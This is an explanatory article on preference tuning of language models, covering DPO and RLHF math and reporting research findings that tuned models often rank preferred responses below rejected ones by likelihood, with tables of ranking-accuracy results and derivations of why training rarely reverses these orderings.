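# When a language model's likelihood ordering disagrees with what it generates and judges

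## Three ways to read a preference from a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers first train to predict ordinary text and then tune on human preferences. During tuning, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to favour the one they prefer.

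A researcher can check whether a tuned model now has the preference in three ways: compare the probabilities the model gives to the two responses, let the model write its own response and see how good it is, or show the model both responses and ask which is better. These methods often give different results. A model may write good responses, and pick them out when asked, while giving a higher probability to the response that people disliked.

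### The probability of a response

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole response then follows from the chain rule of probability: take the probability of the first token given the prompt, multiply it by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and carry on to the marker that ends the response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens,

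$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. This product is the sequence likelihood of the response.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate the likelihood of "I want English food" using a simple model built from questions people asked a restaurant guide. They multiply the probabilities 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, the last being the chance that the sentence stops after "food", and get 0.000031. This model looks back only one word, while a modern one uses everything before the current token, but the multiplication is the same. Even this short sentence has a tiny likelihood, and a response of several hundred tokens can have one too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities,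 which gives the restaurant sentence a log-likelihood of about −10.4. This doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

Length makes a large difference. Every token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long responses tend to have low likelihoods whatever their merit. Suppose every token in two responses has probability 0.8. At 100 tokens the likelihood is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and at 200 tokens about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which makes the shorter response some five billion times more probable. Length normalisation removes this penalty by averaging the log probabilities where the sequence likelihood sums them:

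$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, build a training method on this average. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the length-normalised likelihood. It is 0.8 for both responses in the example and about 0.125 for the restaurant sentence. However, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised likelihoods, so an ordering based on them may reveal little about what the model would write. They report results both with and without length normalisation.

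The plain sequence likelihood is directly related to how often the model writes a response. To generate a response, software draws a first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again for the next token, and repeats this until it draws the end marker. A response with likelihood 0.12 therefore appears in about 12 samples out of 100. Developers often change the odds with a setting called temperature. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the single likeliest token. Even then, the whole response may not be the likeliest one, because a likely first token can lead into many continuations that are each improbable.

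### Preference pairs and the training built on them

A model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference tuning, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the numbering of the year 2009. Developers correct this in post-training. One part of it, instruction tuning, trains the model to match example answers token by token. Another part, preference tuning, trains it on whole responses by contrasting a better one with a worse one.

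The data for it are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, where raters preferred $y_w$. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

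Neither response has to be one that the model in training would write. Researchers call text on-policy if the model itself generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, and much preference data is off-policy. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, built their pairs with two models from another company. The large Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred responses, and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the dispreferred ones.

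To train on such comparisons, one needs some account of how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

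The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. They then let the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this second stage as

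$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward over responses that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the two models have drifted apart. It is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the two models' likelihoods. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and because without it the language model could collapse into a few high-scoring responses.

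Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, pursues this goal without a separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result about which model maximises the RLHF objective. It is the reference model with every response's likelihood reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

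$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the likelihoods sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but likelihoods, and it yields a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

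$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big),$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Here $\rho_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has so far raised or lowered the likelihood of the preferred response, and $\rho_l$ is the same fraction for the dispreferred one. Their logarithms differ by a positive amount if training has favoured the preferred response more. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the difference, so that with a small $\beta$ the model has to move further from the reference model to achieve the same loss. The logistic function converts the result into a Bradley-Terry probability that the raters would choose as they did, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

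The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the implicit reward of a response.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both fractions equal one and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair, even pairs where the model gives the dispreferred response the higher likelihood. Each training step then pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs where the implicit reward most favors the dispreferred response.

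DPO caught on mainly because it takes fewer computing resources. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps only two. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant, but judges that reinforcement learning gives slightly better results. Training recipes have since grown much longer, and preference tuning is now one stage among several.

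### Three measures of preference

**Likelihood ordering** compares the likelihoods a model assigns to the two responses in a preference pair. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has a likelihood at least as high as the dispreferred one. The model generates no text in this test and only assigns likelihoods to text it is given, which is usually off-policy. Tuned models have surprisingly low ranking accuracy.

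The **win rate** is based on answers the model generates to a set of prompts. A judge compares each answer with a rival's answer to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Human judges are the standard for evaluating other judges, but they are expensive, so most published win rates come from a strong language model acting as judge. AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks Meng and colleagues use, has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the rival and the judge.

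A win rate thus depends on the judge, the rival and the sampling settings as well as on the model. Rafailov and colleagues checked this on summaries of Reddit posts. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred their DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. At high temperatures, the reinforcement-learning model could lose its advantage over its untuned base. In one comparison, human volunteers chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time when asked which summary was better and 54% when also asked to consider concision, because it tended to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries when asked the simpler question. On single judgements, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with one another (67 to 70% against 65%). These results suggest that GPT-4 can judge large differences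 between models but is unreliable for differences of a few points.

**Stated judgement.** The prompt contains the original question and both responses, and asks which response is better. The model again generates its answer from next-token probabilities, but for a different prompt. No rule of probability relates the chance that it writes "the first one" after reading both responses to the likelihood of the first response given the question alone. A stated judgement can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which language-model judges failed to notice that a response had ignored its instructions.

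### A toy example

Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the largest, and the model has these likelihoods for whole responses:

| Response | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Jupiter. | 0.12 |
| Jupiter is the largest. | 0.12 |
| It is Jupiter. | 0.12 |
| That would be Jupiter. | 0.12 |
| The largest planet is Jupiter. | 0.12 |
| Saturn. | 0.20 |
| All other responses together | 0.20 |

In one preference pair, the preferred response is "The largest planet is Jupiter." and the dispreferred response is "Saturn." The model assigns them probabilities of 0.12 and 0.20, so it ranks the pair incorrectly. It also ranks "Saturn." above each of the other good phrasings, so its ranking accuracy over all five possible pairs is zero.

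At temperature 1, at least 60% of the model's samples are correct, because the five good phrasings share that much probability. Against a rival that is right half the time, the model's win rate is at least 55% if the judge prefers right answers to wrong ones and otherwise picks at random. If someone shows the model "Saturn." beside "The largest planet is Jupiter." and asks which is better, it may well choose Jupiter with probability 0.95. This is consistent with the table, which lists only likelihoods for the original question.

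Length normalisation corrects the order of some of these pairs but not others. If the full stop and the end marker count as tokens, "Saturn." has three tokens and a length-normalised likelihood of 0.58. "The largest planet is Jupiter." has seven tokens and scores 0.74, which puts that pair in the right order. "Jupiter." is equally correct, but it has three tokens and scores 0.49, so it still ranks below "Saturn." The sampling settings also matter. Two of the good phrasings open with "Jupiter", for a combined probability of 0.24 against 0.20 for "Saturn", so the model also answers correctly at temperature 0, unless the remaining scattered probability changes which opening word is most likely. If all five good phrasings had opened with different words, the model would answer "Saturn." at temperature 0.

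The opposite disagreement is also possible. If the probability of "The largest planet is Jupiter." rises to 0.21, the other four good phrasings fall to 0.02 each, and the freed probability goes to wrong answers other than "Saturn," the model orders the original pair correctly. But if the scattered responses are all wrong, only 29% of its samples are right.

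## Ranking accuracy: what tuned models score and what they could score

### How researchers compute the score

In symbols, the ranking accuracy of a model $\pi$ on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs is

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D};\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Random guessing scores 50%. Replacing sequence likelihoods with length-normalised likelihoods gives a length-normalised ranking accuracy, which can be quite different from the unnormalised one.

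Two different responses almost never have exactly the same likelihood, so it hardly matters how the formula treats ties. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, counts them as errors. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives ties half a point in a related score, which measures how training has changed the two likelihoods relative to the reference model.

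Pairs on which raters tied are more of a problem, because they have no preferred response. Chen and colleagues count a model as correct on a tied pair only if the likelihoods it gives the two responses differ by less than 0.01. Taken literally, this rule would count nearly every tied pair as correct, because hardly any full-length response has a likelihood as high as 0.01. But including tied pairs lowered the models' unnormalised scores by five to six points, which suggests that they actually compared log-likelihoods. The scores below exclude tied pairs.

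Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt. For these, Chen and colleagues give the model a point only if it sorts all the responses in the raters' order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. The standard is harsh because a model that orders five of the six pairs correctly still gets no point.

Chen and colleagues trace the aim of ranking responses correctly to machine-learning research from before chatbots, which used pairwise comparisons to train models that sort candidates. Researchers carried this aim over to language models in several methods, including SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and RRHF (rank responses to align language models with human feedback). Methods of this family treat the probability of a response as a score for its quality, as Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) explain in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference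 Optimization*. Rafailov and colleagues similarly write that DPO "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred" responses. This increase doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If the preferred response goes from a millionth as likely as the other to a thousandth as likely, its relative log probability has risen a great deal, but the model still orders the pair wrongly.

Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because it motivated the design of many training methods and DPO works on the same comparison between two likelihoods. They say they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

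### Scores of released models

Chen and colleagues list scores for 14 open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 7B (2024). None has many more than seven billion parameters. Four had gone through preference tuning: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tülu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. The other ten were base models or had received only instruction tuning. The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each of six datasets, using the test split where one existed. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models.

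| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Guessing | Length-normalised | Unnormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | Crowdworkers comparing chatbot replies | 50% | 49.5–52.9% | 45.5–46.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Votes on Reddit | 50% | 40.6–45.3% | 23.1–24.8% |
| Alpaca Farm (validation) | Several human raters per pair | 50% | 49.8–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Machine-generated pairs | 50% | 56.6–95.1% | 65.9–79.6% |
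| UltraFeedback, exact order of four | GPT-4 | 4.2% | 2.1–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |
| StackExchange, exact order | Votes and accepted answers | Depends on the number of answers | 28.3–33.2% | 12.7–22.6% |

With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about ±3 percentage points, or ±4.3 by the more cautious bound that Li uses, so the normalised scores on HH-RLHF are indistinguishable from guessing. On UltraFeedback, every model did worse than guessing, with or without normalisation.

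The unnormalised scores are similar across very different models. On HH-RLHF, GPT-2 gets 46.0% and Llama 2 7B Chat gets 46.2%, though Llama 2 is a much better chatbot. Ranking accuracy on these pairs seems to depend mostly on features of the pairs that affect all models alike, such as the lengths of the responses, rather than on the quality of a model's answers. Stanford Human Preferences shows this most clearly. If a model orders only 24% of pairs correctly, reversing its orderings would raise its accuracy to about 76%. Its likelihoods therefore carry information about which comment Reddit users preferred, but it usually gives the higher likelihood to the comment they liked less.

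Scores can also vary between samples of the same dataset. GPT-2's normalised score is 40.6% on the test split of Stanford Human Preferences and 56.9% on the training split. GPT-2 appeared three years before the paper that introduced this dataset, so it can't have been trained on the labels. The two splits must differ in content, and the 16-point gap between them is larger than any gain from preference tuning on this dataset.

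Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise is the exception to the low scores. Eleven of the 14 models exceed 90% on it after length normalisation. Base models do about as well as tuned ones. For example, Llama 2 7B scores 93.6% and its chat version 94.5%. Language models can evidently order some kinds of pairs very well by likelihood without preference tuning.

### Before and after preference tuning

Developers sometimes release a model both before and after preference tuning, which allows a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for both Zephyr 7B SFT, an instruction-tuned model (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), and Zephyr 7B DPO, the same model after DPO.

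| Dataset | Normalised, before → after DPO | Unnormalised, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 49.5 → 50.9% | 46.2 → 46.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 43.9 → 42.5% | 23.5 → 23.4% |
| Alpaca Farm | 54.5 → 54.3% | 41.5 → 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 94.3 → 95.1% | 78.9 → 79.6% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order | 2.7 → 3.5% | 1.5 → 1.8% |
| StackExchange, exact order | 32.2 → 33.0% | 22.3 → 22.3% |

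None of Zephyr's scores changed by more than 1.4 points, and some fell. Even on UltraFeedback, which its developers used for DPO, Zephyr ranks the four responses correctly less often than random guessing would. The small changes on the other five datasets may be less surprising, since Zephyr wasn't trained to predict preferences such as Reddit votes. Tülu 2 7B's scores changed even less, by at most 0.9 points on any dataset.

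Gemma's normalised score on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, by contrast, drops from 93.1% for the base model to 56.6% for the tuned one, while its unnormalised score stays at about 77%. So tuning can change a likelihood ordering a lot, though here it made the ordering worse.

Instruction tuning doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues trained several base models on the preferred responses alone and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy. This didn't surprise them, because a model that sees only the preferred responses learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

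### What perfect training would achieve

A tuned model could score low even if training succeeded, because the training objective may not require it to rank every pair correctly. RLHF and DPO penalise a model for moving away from the reference model, so when the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred response, the best compromise may be to leave the pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, the score a model would get if it optimised the objective perfectly with access to the raters' true preferences.

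The calculation starts from the formula for the model that maximises the RLHF objective. In the ratio of two likelihoods for the same prompt, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta}.$$

Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\alpha = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, and solving for the difference in rewards gives $e^{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)} = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. This removes the unknown rewards from the formula:

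$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal model orders the pair correctly if this ratio is greater than one. Let $c$ be the lead that the reference model gives to the dispreferred response, meaning its log-likelihood for that response minus its log-likelihood for the preferred one. After taking logarithms, the condition becomes

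$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > c.$$

The left side is the correction that the raters' agreement can produce, and the right side is the error this correction must overcome. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that meet the condition.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes that response about 485 million times as likely. A small difference per token can produce a ratio this large. Two responses of 200 tokens can differ by this much if their average token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.72.

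If 75% of raters prefer the better response, the odds are 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is 1.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives a correction of 11 nats. The dispreferred response keeps a lead of 9 nats, so even the optimal model assigns it about 8,000 times the probability of the preferred one. If 90% of raters agree, the odds are 9 to 1 and the correction is 22 nats, which makes the preferred response about seven times as likely as the other. The order changes at about 88% agreement. Below that level, a model that orders the pair correctly has moved further from its reference than the optimal model would.

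### The alignment gap

Applying the formula requires $\alpha$, but most preference datasets record only a single judgement or a majority verdict. Chen and colleagues use Alpaca Farm because it includes individual raters' votes. They don't know which $\beta$ the developers of some models used, so they try five values (0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and report the minimum, median and maximum.

| Model | Normalised: actual | Normalised: idealised (min. / median / max.) | Unnormalised: actual | Unnormalised: idealised (min. / median / max.) |
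|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% |

The alignment gap is the difference between a model's actual score and its idealised one. Measured to the median idealised score, the gap ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The 19-point gap is for Gemma's normalised score, and all the others are at least 44 points. On these numbers, the penalty for moving away from the reference model explains very little of the poor performance, since a model trained perfectly under that penalty would order nearly all the pairs correctly.

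However, there are good reasons to doubt the idealised percentages. They depend heavily on $\beta$ and on how the calculation treats unanimous votes. Alpaca Farm has four raters per pair, so apart from ties the recorded agreement is either 75% or 100%. Complete agreement would make the correction infinite, and the optimal model would then order the pair correctly whatever the reference model did. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the losing response a share of 0.001. The formula then yields these corrections:

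| $\beta$ | Largest lead reversed if three of four raters agree | Largest lead reversed if all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 691 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 69 nats |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 5 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 10 | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats |

The figure of 0.001 is a convention. If it were 0.01, the correction for a unanimous pair at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 46 nats instead of 69. Four raters are also too few to estimate $\alpha$ well. Suppose that 80% of all possible raters would prefer one response. Four raters drawn at random will all prefer it about 41% of the time. The calculation will then use 99.9% agreement and give a correction of 69 nats, although the true agreement warrants only 14. The correction can also be too small. If the true figure is 90%, a vote of three to one is quite likely, and it halves the correction.

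The reported unnormalised minimum of 91% is hard to reconcile with the formula. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller correction, so the minimum should come from $\beta = 10$. At that value, the correction can reverse only leads of less than 0.69 nats (a factor of two), even when raters are unanimous. Tülu 2 7B, the model before DPO, orders 42% of these pairs correctly. The correction could raise this to 91% only if the model misordered about half of all pairs by less than a factor of two, which is implausible for whole responses. Two 100-token responses differ by 1.3 nats if their average token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.79.

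The normalised figures also make wrong orderings look far easier to reverse than they are. The formula describes whole responses, but the normalised calculation, as written, adds the full correction of 6.9 nats to the difference between two per-token averages. Over a 200-token response, that correction amounts to about 0.03 nats per token.

The gap of 19 to 59 points is therefore best read as a rough indication. Perfect training would probably do considerably better than actual training, at least for the two DPO models, Zephyr and Tülu 2. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of both used a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which a unanimous vote can overcome a lead of tens of nats. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, and accuracy under perfect training may well be lower than the 97 to 99% that most of the medians suggest.

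### Scores at different settings of β

Liu and colleagues provide a useful check because they trained models at several values of $\beta$. They started from Tülu 2 7B and the instruction-tuned model behind Zephyr, which they call Mistral 7B. They ran DPO on the two-response version of UltraFeedback and measured unnormalised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

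| | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 70.4% | 68.0% |

At the usual setting of 0.1, neither model does better than chance on pairs like those it was trained on. This supports the main finding of Chen and colleagues with a simpler test than putting four responses in exact order. But the same method and data reach about 70% ranking accuracy when the tie to the reference model is weak enough, and an objective without a reference model got Mistral 7B to 69.7%.

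These gains had a drawback, since the output of Tülu 2 7B degenerated at $\beta = 0.005$. The table also can't confirm the formula for the optimal model, because two effects could produce this pattern. A smaller $\beta$ allows larger corrections at the optimum, but it also makes a model move further from its reference to reach any given loss.

### Newer measurements

Later studies report higher scores, but it is often unclear whether they measure the same thing. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO and obtained ranking accuracies of 65 to 82% on UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data. They define ranking accuracy by likelihood, as Chen and colleagues do. Their analysis also uses a difference between transformed log-likelihoods, and they treat its sign as equivalent to the likelihood ordering for most methods. The two aren't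 equivalent for SimPO, which averages over tokens, because averaging can reverse the order of two responses of different lengths.

Deng and colleagues report 69.7% for DPO on the base version of Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues, with nearly the same starting model and data, found 49.5% by likelihood at $\beta = 0.1$ and 71.8% by implicit reward. Deng and colleagues may have measured something closer to the implicit reward or used a smaller $\beta$, since they tuned the settings of each method. If their figures are likelihood orderings, they are much higher than those of the models released in 2023 and 2024. The same DPO models averaged only 53 to 56% on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtler differences between responses.

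Li measured length-normalised ranking accuracy for the Qwen2.5 family on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark originally meant for reward models.

| Size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% |

The tuned model scores higher at every size, but for the two smallest sizes the difference is within the margin of error. Increasing the base model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 11 points, while tuning adds at most about 4.5. Using Qwen's own chat format for the prompt raises the tuned 3B model's score from 72.3% to 77.2%.

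Li used different pairs, so this table doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Scores were high on code and lower on adversarial prompts, refusals and safety. RewardBench includes many code pairs in which the right and wrong answers differ by only a token or two, so length and style can't distort the ranking. Li therefore treats ranking accuracy as a property of a model, a scoring rule and a set of pairs together. The same model could score 77% on RewardBench and 52% on HH-RLHF.

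Training on longer rankings may also help. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares several methods that learn from ordered lists of responses. With every method, models recovered the target order better than they did before alignment, and some of the smaller models improved the most.

The evidence on released models covers only those with up to about eight billion parameters that came out between 2019 and 2024. Qwen2.5 is the newest family among them, and there appear to be no comparable scores for the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026. Scores rose with model size in Li's results, so large models would plausibly do better on RewardBench. There is less reason to expect this on HH-RLHF, where a seven-billion-parameter chatbot and GPT-2 order the pairs almost equally badly.

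## Why preference training rarely reverses an ordering

Tuned models order preference pairs hardly better than the models they started from, although their training loss falls steadily. This is possible because DPO's loss measures how much the preferred response's likelihood has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began. That relative likelihood can rise a great deal while the rejected response remains the more likely of the two.

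### Improvement without a correct order

The gain $g$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-likelihood of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. In the notation of the DPO loss, $g = \log \rho_w - \log \rho_l$, and the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$.

Suppose again that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 20 nats. Before training, the gain is zero and the loss is 0.693. Training then produces a gain of 15 nats, which lowers the loss to 0.201. But the dispreferred response still leads by 5 nats, so the model gives it about 148 times the probability of the preferred one. The loss is low anyway because it depends only on the gain, not on the initial 20-nat gap.

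The loss can also be high on a pair the model orders correctly. If the reference model favours the preferred response by 20 nats and training reduces this lead to 10, the loss rises to 1.31 while the order stays correct. So the loss on a pair doesn't, alone, show whether the model orders it correctly.

### The loss that a correct order requires

Chen and colleagues prove an exact threshold. As before, $c$ is the number of nats by which the reference model favours the dispreferred response (its log-ratio for the pair). The trained model orders the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair satisfies

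$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The preferred response starts $c$ nats behind and training moves it forward by $g$ nats, so its final lead is $g - c$.
2. The order is correct exactly when this lead is at least zero, which means $g \ge c$.
3. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$ falls as $g$ rises. The gain is therefore at least $c$ exactly when the loss is at or below the value it takes at $g = c$, which is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

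For $\beta = 0.1$ the thresholds are:

| Reference model's lead for the dispreferred response, $c$ | Likelihood ratio | Loss needed for a correct order | Update strength at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 1 nat | 2.7 | 0.644 | 95% |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 nats | 485 million | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 1.3% |

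The last column concerns the size of the training steps. DPO scales its update for each pair by $\sigma(-\beta g)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gain $g$ grows. On a pair with $c = 50$, the update is almost zero by the time the order is about to change.

Leads of this size are common. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 46.7 nats in the reference log-ratio for Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. A typical fall in the loss represents a much smaller gain. At $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.6 corresponds to only 2 nats.

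The theorem restates the definition of the loss, so we can't use it alone to predict whether training will reach the threshold. The thresholds also depend on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the loss only has to fall to 0.474 to reverse a lead of 50 nats. The gain needed is still 50 nats, but the updates are at 76% of their starting strength when the order changes. This fits the experiments of Liu and colleagues, whose models ordered more pairs correctly with smaller $\beta$.

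A related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), can leave a pair in the wrong order even at zero loss. To prevent overfitting, IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that is smallest when the gain equals a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a hyperparameter. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats. If the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 8 nats, a model that meets the target exactly still favours it by 3. Chen and colleagues point out that, to order every pair correctly, the target would have to exceed the largest margin by which the reference model favours a dispreferred response in the dataset, or vary from pair to pair.

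### How many pairs change order during training

To see how often the order changes in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. They followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model ordered them correctly and whether the current model did.

When the validation loss, which is the loss on pairs held out from training, starts to rise, the model is fitting peculiarities of its training data, so developers usually keep the version with the lowest validation loss. In a run of Pythia 2.8B, that version had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model had increased its gains on pairs already in the right order. Some pairs went from right to wrong. The ranking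 accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise.

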